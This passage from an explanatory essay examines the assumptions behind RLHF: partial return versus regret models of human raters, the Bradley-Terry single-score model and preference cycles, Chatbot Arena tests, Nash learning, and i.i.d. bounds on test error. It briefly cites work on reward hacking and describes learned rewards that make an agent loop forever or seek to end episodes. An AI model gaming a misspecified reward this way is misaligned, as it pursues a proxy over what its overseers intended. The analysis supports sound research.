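Changing the prize from 11 to 9 changes the best action but does not change any preference based on partial return. An algorithm given only these preferences cannot determine whether the agent should gamble.

Random errors help in principle, because under the exponential rule their frequency depends on the difference in reward. With β at 1, a rater would wrongly prefer the safe clip to the winning clip about 2 times in 100,000 if the prize is 11 and about 12 times in 100,000 if it is 9. No realistic study could measure the gap between those error rates, and the calculation works only if people's errors follow the exponential rule exactly. Knox and colleagues reasonably call such reliance on noise a crutch.

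They also simulated gambles on small grids, giving each model 3,000 comparisons generated under its own assumption. With a prize of 1,000 and a loss of 50, the partial-return model produced near-optimal behaviour on none of the ten grids, whether or not the comparisons contained random errors. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 1,000, it succeeded on all ten grids when the comparisons contained errors and on none when they didn't. The regret model succeeded on every grid in all of these conditions.

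A second failure does not depend on whether raters make errors. Consider the van again, which loses 1 point per step:

1. Add 2 to the reward for every step, so that the van now gains 1 point per step.
2. A clip of three steps then contains 6 more points than before, and so does any other clip of three steps.
3. The difference between the two clips stays the same, so every predicted preference stays the same.
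4. The best behaviour is reversed. A van that loses points should reach the goal as quickly as possible, whereas a van that gains points should stay away from it for ever.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy only when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. If every episode has the same number of steps, the constant changes all totals equally. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes from their experiments because an episode that ends when a robot falls over gives away information about the task, but the change also protected their method from this effect of an added constant. They knew that comparisons did not determine the overall level of the reward, and they shifted the learned rewards to average zero.

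Other researchers also adopted fixed-length episodes, and Knox and colleagues think this may be partly because partial return performs badly without them. If so, the standard experimental set-up made one of the assumption's weaknesses hard to see. Knox and colleagues' remedy is to include some clips in which the episode ends early and to set the reward after the end to zero. This determines the overall level of the reward, but it assumes that raters also assign zero value to the time after the end.

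### The test with human raters

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 pretend dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and either ended the episode. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers taught these rules to people recruited online and let them practise. Because everyone had learned the same reward function, the researchers could calculate both scores for every clip. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long.

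Of 143 people, 58 did badly on a comprehension survey, and another 35 at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The researchers excluded both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. They measured each model's test loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the answers people gave. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62, and the regret model had a loss of 0.57.

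The regret model clearly does better than partial return, but neither predicts individual answers well. With a loss of 0.57, the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 0.56 to the answer a person gave, compared with 0.54 for partial return and 0.50 for guessing. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable because people could also answer that two clips were the same. The exclusions may also have favoured regret, since they kept the people who understood the task best and could most easily recognise a good decision.

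A third model, which could weight the parts of the regret formula freely, did better still, with a loss of 0.55. It gave the value of the final situation 0.94 times as much weight as the rewards inside the clip, and the value of the starting situation about half as much. The partial-return model sets both weights to zero. People in this game cared where a clip ended, but they gave less weight to where it began than the regret model assumes. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve any of the three models.

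The researchers then used each model to learn a reward function from the preferences and trained a policy on that function. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour. This suggests that partial return may be good enough when data are plentiful, although the reward function in this test had only six numbers to learn.

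The partial-return policy's performance also depended on extra data that Knox and colleagues had collected to help partial return. With only the first 1,437 preferences, that policy scored −12.7 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best possible, while the regret policy scored 0.999. Leaving out only the pairs with early endings had the same effect, as expected from the problem with constant shifts.

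One result from Knox and colleagues' simulations favours the older assumption, partial return. When they generated preferences with one model and learned from them with the other, assuming partial return when the raters judged by regret did less harm than assuming regret when they judged by partial return. Regret is therefore the riskier choice for a designer who has no idea how her raters judge. Knox and colleagues do not find this worrying, because real people do not seem to follow partial return.

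### Why the wrong assumption often works

Many systems trained on the assumption that people add up rewards perform well, which is puzzling if people do not judge clips that way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The partial-return and regret models both add up a number for each step of a clip and compare the totals. An algorithm that assumes partial return treats this number as the reward. If people actually judge by regret, the number it learns is the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available.

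In the van example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because the van wastes one move and needs another to come back. If a programmer mistakes these advantages for rewards, the best possible total from any situation is 0, and the van can get it only by choosing an action with an advantage of 0 at every step. Those are exactly the best actions under the true reward. The same proof shows that if any learned function whose highest value in every situation is 0 is used as a reward, the best policy takes the highest-scoring action each time.

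Mistaking the advantage for a reward can even speed up learning. The true reward for reaching a goal may arrive only after many steps, whereas the advantage immediately shows whether each step was good. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when it trained on the learned advantage than on the true reward.

But real data give only an approximation, and its highest value is not exactly 0 everywhere. Suppose the learned numbers are all 1.5 too high, which comparisons of equally long clips cannot rule out. A step towards the goal now earns 1.5 and a step back loses 0.5. The van gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so it will do that for ever and never reach the goal. If every such loop loses points, the agent will instead try to end the episode, even in tasks where it should keep going.

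Knox and colleagues checked this account in 1,080 runs on small grids, with simulated raters who judged by regret. They compared treating the learned function as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action. The two methods performed equally well in all but 75 runs, and in 73 of those the total for the best loop correctly predicted which method would do better. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of an episode moved the highest values closer to 0, but not all the way. The paper concludes that the wrong assumption is not ruinous on average, but warns against trusting it because it often gives the agent an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of an episode.

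The explanation also applies to chatbots. Developers usually ask raters to compare single replies, then train the model to maximize each reply's score without counting later turns of the conversation. If the score is a reward, ignoring later turns needs a justification, and comparisons of single replies cannot show how much those turns should count. If the score is an advantage, it already reflects how good the reply is for the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The same code works under both interpretations. Which one is right depends on whether raters consider the rest of the conversation, and a study of delivery vans cannot establish whether they do.

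The choice of model matters more when people or programs judge unfinished work, as *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for language models that reason in several steps. Automatic annotators may score an incomplete chain of reasoning only by the rewards it has earned so far, whereas people imagine how it is likely to continue. Some researchers have already switched models. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, cites the 2022 study as its reason for not using partial return to simulate human preferences.

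### Training raters to fit the model

Researchers can also reduce misspecification by changing how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make raters follow either partial return or regret without changing what the raters wanted. They compared raters guided toward each model with unguided raters in the delivery game.

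In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return next to it, a second saw its regret, and a third saw neither. Each group had about 40 people, and nobody was told to use the numbers. Showing either number moved people's preferences significantly towards the matching model, and the algorithm then learned better rewards. This method could not work in practice, because calculating the numbers requires already knowing the reward function.

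Next they taught two groups of ten people to calculate one of the two scores and base their answers on it. Both groups' answers again moved towards the intended model. Training in regret improved the learned rewards, but training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the partial return model's identifiability problems. Getting raters to satisfy an assumption therefore does not help much if their answers then lack the information the algorithm needs.

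When another set of raters had to apply their training to a new spaceship game, only the partial-return group's judgements moved significantly towards the model they had been trained in. Raters trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room for improvement, because untrained raters already fitted the regret model better than the trained partial-return group fitted the partial-return model.

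The easiest method was to change the question. Some untrained raters answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". With nine people per group, asking about outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. Asking about decision-making produced a smaller shift towards regret, which was not significant. The learned rewards improved in both cases.

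These results come from small groups playing simple games, but they suggest that wording can affect which model fits. The 2017 instruction to judge only what happens in the clip resembles the question about immediate outcomes, so it may have made the judgments of Christiano and colleagues' raters fit partial return more closely. A drawback of such an instruction is that a rater who follows it strictly has to approve of the car that is about to hit the wall.

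Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, including the 2022 critique's two lead authors, still describe partial return as appealing because it makes learning a reward function simpler and because of "the amount of research that has been built upon it".

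## The assumption that one score per answer explains every comparison

The partial-return and regret models make different assumptions about how people score a clip, but both give each clip a single score and predict comparisons from the differences between scores. Chatbot developers do the same with whole answers. These predictions can be wrong however good the reward model is, because some patterns of comparisons don't fit any set of scores.

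### From chess ratings to chatbots

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that the Elo system, which the World Chess Federation uses to rate players, is still based on the chess formula Zermelo published in 1929. The model suits chess well because each player meets many opponents and the federation wants a single number for strength.

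Chatbot Arena closely imitates a chess league. Visitors to the site ask a question, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site first published Elo scores, then switched to Bradley-Terry scores, which are better for statistical estimation (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

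A reward model uses the same formula on very different data. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) reports that each chatbot in the Arena had played more than 26,000 matches on average, whereas an answer in a reward model's training data usually appears in only one comparison. One comparison is far too few to estimate a separate score for each answer, so the network has to predict scores from the text, including for answers that no rater has seen.

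Sun and colleagues add that the early RLHF papers did not explain what makes a rater's judgement random, as a chess result is, or what one must assume to treat it as random. Christiano and colleagues are a partial exception, because they allowed for careless answers. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, October 2026) still presents a standard justification from economics. This justification assumes that a rater perceives each answer's reward plus some random noise and picks the answer with the larger total. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, and is independent for the two answers, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. Independence is doubtful when the two answers are nearly alike.

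### The training loss and the product rule

To train a reward model, a developer looks for scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. With β absorbed into the scores, the probability that the winning answer w beats the losing answer l is σ(s_w − s_l), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Multiplying these probabilities over all comparisons, taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the quantity to minimise:

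loss = −Σ log σ(s_w − s_l)

A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the winner's score is 1 point higher than the loser's, and 1.31 if it is 1 point lower. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The loss is short, works with any network, and needs no information except which answer won.

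Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model but keeps the formula. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation:

1. Standard RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Call the weight of this penalty λ (most papers write β).
2. The best possible policy gives an answer y the probability π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z. Here π₀ is the starting model, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
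3. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z.
4. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z, which nobody could compute, cancels.

The resulting loss depends only on the chatbot's own probabilities. The cancellation in the last step works because the Bradley-Terry model reduces a comparison to a difference between two scores, so a developer who drops this assumption cannot use the derivation. Raheja and Pochhi's overview of seven training methods lists four as based on the Bradley-Terry model, including standard RLHF and DPO.

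One score per answer has a strong consequence. Score differences add up along a chain of comparisons, so the odds multiply, as they do in Pitis's derivation:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

If people choose soup over curry by 2 to 1 and curry over salad by 3 to 1, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that they will choose soup over salad by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Because of this product rule, the model needs only 128 score differences to predict all 8,256 possible pairings in a league of 129 chatbots. The rule also makes the model easy to refute, because one can ask people to compare soup with salad and check the prediction.

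### Three consistent people and a cycle

Suppose three diners rank the dishes as follows.

| Diner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | soup | curry | salad |
| Bea | curry | salad | soup |
| Cal | salad | soup | curry |

Two of the three people prefer soup to curry, two prefer curry to salad, and two prefer salad to soup. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds from the first two majorities and predicts odds of 4 to 1 for soup over salad, or 80%, but the true figure is 33%. The model fits all three majorities best when it gives the dishes the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair.

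Each diner answers carefully and consistently. The cycle appears only when someone pools their answers without recording who gave them, as developers usually do when they train reward models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the observation to Ramon Llull's writings on church elections in the thirteenth century. The Marquis de Condorcet later gave it a mathematical form. Psychologists have argued since Amos Tversky's experiments in 1969 about whether a single person's preferences can form a cycle, but pooled data can contain cycles even if no individual's preferences do.

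*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to show how unstable the result can be. Suppose 34% of a city's diners share Ann's ranking, 33% share Bea's and 33% share Cal's. Soup then gets the highest score by a slight margin, so a system that maximises the score serves soup to everyone. If one diner in a hundred switches from Ann's ranking to Bea's, the system serves curry to everyone instead.

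### What a single score recovers when raters differ

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as the rater's identity or the instructions she received. They prove that if unlimited data cover all pairs equally, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others.

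When the loss is at its minimum, each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Predicted wins increase with score, so the option with the higher score must also have won more often on average.

The Borda count can disagree with the majority. Suppose 60% of diners share Ann's ranking, 40% share Bea's, and nobody shares Cal's.

| Dish | Beats soup | Beats curry | Beats salad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
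| Soup | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Curry | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Salad | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Curry gets the highest score, although most diners prefer soup to curry. The fitted model predicts that curry beats soup about 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. Ranking curry first isn't necessarily a bad choice, since 40% of diners rank soup last and nobody ranks curry last. But the developer didn't choose this compromise and may not know that it results from the loss function.

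The compromise also depends on which pairs the raters saw. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, training finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones on average. Closeness here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. If 98% of the comparisons in the example were between soup and curry, soup would come first. A developer can therefore change which answer ranks first by changing how often each pair is compared, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

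Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model is exactly right if, for each question, the winning and losing answers are independent draws from two separate sources. A developer can arrange this by producing all the winning answers with one program and all the losing ones with another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing one. A perfect fit to such data would show only that the network can distinguish the two programs, and would not be evidence about how people judge answers.

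A single score also loses information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for poorer students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes each of 80 richer students worse off by 1 unit and each of 20 poorer students better off by 20 units. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so RLHF trains the chatbot to stop mentioning it. If students rated the answers by how much they benefited, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average benefit.

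Combining raters' rankings is a kind of election, so raters who understand this can sometimes get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their rankings, as tactical voters do.

Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, traces the difficulty to the assumption that raters are all making noisy estimates of one common truth. This is plausible for questions such as which summary is more accurate, but less so when people disagree about values. Micha therefore judges the method by the standards of voting theory. One of these is Pareto optimality, which requires that if everybody prefers one answer to another, the result should rank the preferred answer higher. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features, the Bradley-Terry method fails even this test. The Borda count itself always passes, so the failure comes from combining the loss with a restricted reward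 function. Micha describes another rule that passes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in real data. They used comparisons published by Anthropic, in which some raters judged how helpful an answer was and others judged how harmless it was. Developers commonly trained one reward model on both kinds. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. Although the model wasn't told which instructions each rater had, it gave wider ranges where the two goals conflicted. Judging answers by the low end of their ranges then made the model much less likely to score harmful answers above harmless ones when the prompt was a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

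A range of scores can show that raters disagree, but not who they are. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers cannot identify the different types of rater behind the data. Identifying those types requires rankings of three or more answers. For example, the three diners' percentages for every pair could also come from a crowd of identical people who each chose at random with the same two-to-one odds.

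### The test on Chatbot Arena votes

Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that the Bradley-Terry model might be false, and pointed to a statistical result from the 1960s that the error bars on the scores can still be valid even if the model is false. They are right, but the error bars then apply to the best-fitting scores, which may not predict who wins a particular match.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the predictions on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They based their hypothesis on Debreu's objection about near-identical options. Two versions of a chatbot share many quirks, so a voter who dislikes a shared quirk marks both down and compares them on the few details that differ. The better version should then win more often than the scores imply. In the economists' derivation, this means the noise in the two answers is correlated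 and partly cancels.

Bakshi and colleagues could not give every pair its own correction, because votes alone cannot distinguish such corrections from the scores. They sorted the pairs by family relationship before looking at any votes, and added one multiplier k for each kind of relationship:

log-odds(i beats j) = k × (s_i − s_j)

Unrelated chatbots have k = 1 by definition. If the product rule held everywhere, the other multipliers would be 1 as well.

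| Relationship | k, votes to August 2024 | 95% interval | k with ties included | k, votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, the large version of Meta's Llama 3 model (70B) won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive matches against the small version (8B), while their results against the same other opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%.

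The effect persisted in many checks, including separate scores for every week and separate analyses of programming questions. The estimate of its size for versions of one model comes from only 17 pairs of versions and depends a good deal on how one treats ties. The 2025 data set showed an effect in the same direction and, taken as a whole, differed from the Bradley-Terry prediction. But it had a thirteenth as many votes, too few to establish each multiplier separately.

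Similar wording and formatting predicted the effect better than similar meaning did. Similar wording accounted for nearly all of the family effect in the 2025 data, but not in the earlier data. Bakshi and colleagues say they have not established the cause. Differences between voters could produce the same pattern if related chatbots share the features that voters disagree about.

The error hardly matters for the leaderboard itself. Correcting it moved chatbots by 2.2 Elo points on average and by no more than 8, and an 8-point shift turns an even match into about 51 to 49. No two members of the same family swapped places. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated chatbots, for which the product rule held almost exactly.

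The assumption matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. On votes held back for testing, the predicted log-odds between related chatbots were about 9% too close to even. A correction with a few extra parameters roughly halved this error, but Bakshi and colleagues could not establish that a correction learned from older chatbots better predicts which of two newer ones wins. The simplest remedy is to compare the two versions directly. In the study's simulations, about 260 decisive votes between them were enough to estimate the win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points, whereas votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points however many there were.

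Ties were a bigger problem than the product rule. Voters called a tie in 35% of matches between unrelated chatbots and in 44% of matches between versions of the same one. The original model doesn't allow for ties, and the Arena counted each one as half a win for each side. Ameli and colleagues found that two standard extensions from around 1970 still had errors of more than 10% on tie outcomes, and that letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs cut those errors about a hundredfold. Most of the improvement from Bakshi and colleagues' correction also came from predicting ties better.

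It is still unclear whether reward models have the same fault. Their training data often pair two answers from one chatbot to the same question, and these are even more closely related than two versions of a model. But the Arena scores a chatbot across thousands of questions, while a reward model scores one answer to one question, so the Arena's fault may not appear in reward models. In an older set of human judgements of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated k at 1.17 for pairs written by the same model, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone, and they leave the question open.

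Psychologists had evidence against this assumption more than fifty years before anyone used it to train a chatbot. Bakshi and colleagues cite experiments from 1963 onwards in which people distinguished similar options more sharply than a one-score model allows.

### Formal tests of fit and of transitivity

Makur and Singh (2024) observe in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* that statisticians have worked far more on estimating Bradley-Terry scores than on checking whether the model fits. They devised a test that measures how far a set of comparisons is from the nearest set that obeys the model. With n items and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest departure that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), so quadrupling the comparisons per pair halves it. Their test needs no more comparisons per pair than estimating the scores does, so a need for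 extra data is not a reason to skip it.

Makur and Singh also show that a departure of order 1/√n can be enough to make the model's ranking differ from the Borda ranking. This is compatible with Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem because Makur and Singh calculate the scores differently.

Other tests check only for transitivity, the requirement that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Most take transitivity as the starting hypothesis and look for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that finding no such evidence does not establish transitivity, since the sample may be too small. Toyoda's test instead starts from the hypothesis that preferences are not transitive, so rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that they are.

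Neither test suits the data that train reward models. Makur and Singh's test requires a network of comparisons that links all the items, and Toyoda's simulations used between 100 and 900 comparisons of every pair. A typical reward data set consists of isolated pairs, each judged once by one person. Such data cannot contradict the product rule, because nobody compares all three pairs among answers A, B and C. Developers could collect all three comparisons for a small sample of answers, at some cost.

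Comparisons are easy to repeat when a language model does the judging, and developers now use language models to label training data and evaluate other chatbots. Chawla and colleagues asked seven models to choose between pairs of items on four subjects: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each subject had 50 items. The researchers gave every model every pair in both orders and under four wordings of the question.

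Chawla and colleagues tested a requirement somewhat stricter than transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C should be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. Any statistical model with one score per item and independent noise implies this, whatever the shape of the noise. The tested models' choices broke the rule more than chance could explain in nearly every case, and the violations remained significant when the researchers fixed the wording and order. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

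Their explanation is that a language model, like the pooled diners, contains several consistent rankings and draws on a different one each time. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But this can't be the whole explanation, because for one model, Gemma 3 12B, the best-fitting mixture contained only one ranking on three of the four subjects, even though the model's choices still broke the rule. Chawla and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues, who found that when language models judge chatbots, the leaderboard can depend on which chatbot serves as the common opponent.

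### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues require less of a reward model than the Bradley-Terry model does. They argue that because a reward model is used to pick out good answers, it only has to put answers in the right order, not predict how often people will prefer one to another. If every true score were changed in a way that kept the order, such as by tripling it, a system that generates ten answers and returns the highest-scoring one would still return the same answer.

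They therefore tried a simpler method, an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. The classifier's output serves as the score. In more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models and varying amounts of label error, they found this a workable alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss. This is good evidence that the exact formula matters less than its popularity suggests, and it may explain why so many systems trained with the formula work well.

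But the argument covers only picking the best of several answers. Standard RLHF also penalises the chatbot for moving away from its starting model, which makes the size of the scores matter. In the second step of the DPO derivation, with the penalty's weight λ set to 1, a gap of 1 between two rewards multiplies the odds of giving the better answer by 2.7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. A developer can correct for gaps that are all too large by the same factor by adjusting λ, but this doesn't work if only the gaps between similar answers are too large.

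The size of the scores also matters when a system cannot control exactly how good each answer will be. Munos and colleagues show that maximising the average score can conflict with winning comparisons even if the Bradley-Terry model is accurate. Suppose one chatbot's answers always score 0, while another's score 10 40% of the time and −3 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 2.2, but wins only about 43% of comparisons against the first.

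Most importantly, the argument only works if a correct order exists. Sun and colleagues assume that every answer has a true score and that raters make more mistakes when two scores are close. There is no such order for Ann, Bea and Cal as a group. The classifier doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula, but it still gives each answer one score.

### Comparing two answers directly

The main alternative is to compare answers in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a question and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Such a network can represent a cycle of preferences. With enough data, its estimate for soup against curry also does not depend on how often salad appeared in the comparisons.

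A preference model leaves open what the chatbot should do, since there may be no best answer. Munos and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two policies, each trying to give answers that people prefer to the other's. The goal is the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

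When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching to another, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues were the first to study this equilibrium as a goal for learning from human feedback.

If each of the three diners' rankings is equally common, any fixed dish loses to some other dish two times in three, but a menu that serves each dish a third of the time doesn't lose to any other menu. If the rankings' shares are instead 34%, 33% and 33%, the equilibrium is 34% soup, 32% curry and 34% salad, so a small change in the population causes only a small change in the menu. Munos and colleagues consider this fairer to a diverse population than serving soup to everyone.

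This is debatable. The system still has no information about who is asking, so Bea gets soup, her last choice, about a third of the time. In the earlier case, where 60% of diners share Ann's ranking and 40% share Bea's, soup beats both other dishes, and the equilibrium serves it to everyone. The Bradley-Terry model would have served curry, which is nobody's last choice. Nash learning represents the comparisons more accurately, but that does not settle how to treat a minority.

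Training proceeds roughly as follows in the version called Nash-MD:

1. The current chatbot writes an answer to a question.
2. A blend of the current chatbot and the starting model writes a second answer.
3. The preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer the first answer, and this probability serves as the reward.
4. The chatbot adjusts its parameters to increase this reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

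*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty also ensures the game has exactly one equilibrium. In a simplified setting, Munos and colleagues prove that the latest version of the policy approaches this equilibrium. Many older methods guarantee this only for an average over all past versions, which would be impractical to store for a large language model.

A network that reads two answers at once is slow to use. Ranking 10 answers takes 45 comparisons instead of 10 scores, and ranking 100 takes 4,950. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reduces the computation by giving each answer a list of numbers instead of a single one. In the simplest case, the list has two numbers, which describe an arrow from the centre of a circle to its edge. The log-odds between two answers are proportional to the sine of the angle from one arrow to the other. Three arrows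 spaced evenly round the circle each beat the next, and with a scale factor of 0.8 they reproduce the diners' two-thirds majorities. On data that contained cycles, this general preference model predicted nearly every comparison correctly and did far better than a Bradley-Terry model. The test used new pairings from the training data, so it shows that the model can represent cycles but doesn't show whether they are common.

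The circle has a weakness of its own. An arrow beats only those within half a turn of it in one direction, so no fourth arrow can beat all three. The model can't represent a dish that everyone prefers to soup, curry and salad. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists help but that, for any fixed length, some cycle leaves no room for a clear winner. They combine the two approaches:

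log-odds(i beats j) = (s_i − s_j) + cyclic part(i, j)

The ordinary scores represent what people broadly agree on, and the arrows represent the cycles. The combination improved on the earlier models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, for example by 1.23% when built on Gemma 2B, a small language model. Huang and colleagues then used it to train a chatbot. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic judge preferred the chatbot's answers to those of a reference model 44.75% of the time, after an adjustment for length. This was significantly more often than for chatbots trained with either older preference model. Huang and colleagues had also changed the training procedure, so the better preference model may not account for the whole improvement.

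The Arena votes offer less support for these alternatives. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a general preference model to the votes, with four extra numbers for each chatbot, and it predicted new votes hardly any better than plain Bradley-Terry scores. A few corrections based on which chatbots were related worked better than hundreds of parameters learned from the votes alone. Cycles between chatbots seem to be rare or weak, at least when votes are averaged over many questions and voters, but they may still be common between individual answers to a question on which people disagree.

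## The assumption that data are independent draws from one unchanging source

The exponential rule, partial return and the single score are assumptions about how people choose. Nearly all machine learning research also assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each data point is a separate draw from one unchanging source. Rolls of a die fit this description well. Researchers often analyse photographs from the web and patients at a hospital in the same way, although these fit it less well.

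### What a test score estimates

A hospital that buys a program for spotting pneumonia on X-rays wants to know how often the program will be wrong about future patients. Nobody can measure that in advance, so the developer runs the program on labelled X-rays that it did not train on and counts the mistakes. If the test X-rays and the future ones come from the same source, the share of mistakes in the test is an estimate of the true error rate. A bound that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far off this estimate is likely to be:

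P(|test error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Here n is the number of test examples and t is the gap between the measured and true error rates. For 10,000 examples and a gap of 2 percentage points, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.02² = −8, so the bound is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. The chance that a test of this size is off by more than 2 points is therefore less than one in a thousand. This bound is cautious, and an exact calculation for 10,000 examples in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives a chance of at most one in ten thousand.

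Neither calculation requires any knowledge of X-rays or of how the program works, which makes the assumption very convenient. But both go wrong if the examples come in groups. Suppose the 10,000 X-rays come from 100 hospitals, with 100 from each. The hospitals use different scanners, so the program's mistakes on two X-rays from the same hospital have a correlation of 0.1. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this situation, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation:

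effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 917

The 10,000 X-rays contain about as much information as 917 independent ones. If the true error rate is 25%, the typical error of the estimate rises from 0.4 percentage points to 1.4. For 917 independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the chance of the estimate being off by 2 points or more is at most 0.96. Collecting more X-rays from the same hospitals would barely help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 100 / 0.1 = 1,000. Ten X-rays from each of 1,000 hospitals would contain about as much information as 5,260 independent ones.

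Grouping makes a test score less precise. A change of source is worse because the score then estimates the wrong quantity. If all the test X-rays come from city hospitals and the buyer is a rural clinic with older scanners, adding a million more city X-rays will only make the estimate for city hospitals more precise.

Hoeffding's bound also requires the developer to choose a program before looking at the test data. If she tries 1,000 versions and reports the best, the bound on the chance that at least one score is off by more than 2 points is 1,000 times as high, or about 0.67. The bound for an error of more than 3 points is still below 0.0001, so comparing many versions reduces precision only slightly. These bounds no longer hold if she adjusts each version in response to earlier scores, as developers often do.

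### From repeated measurements to the random split

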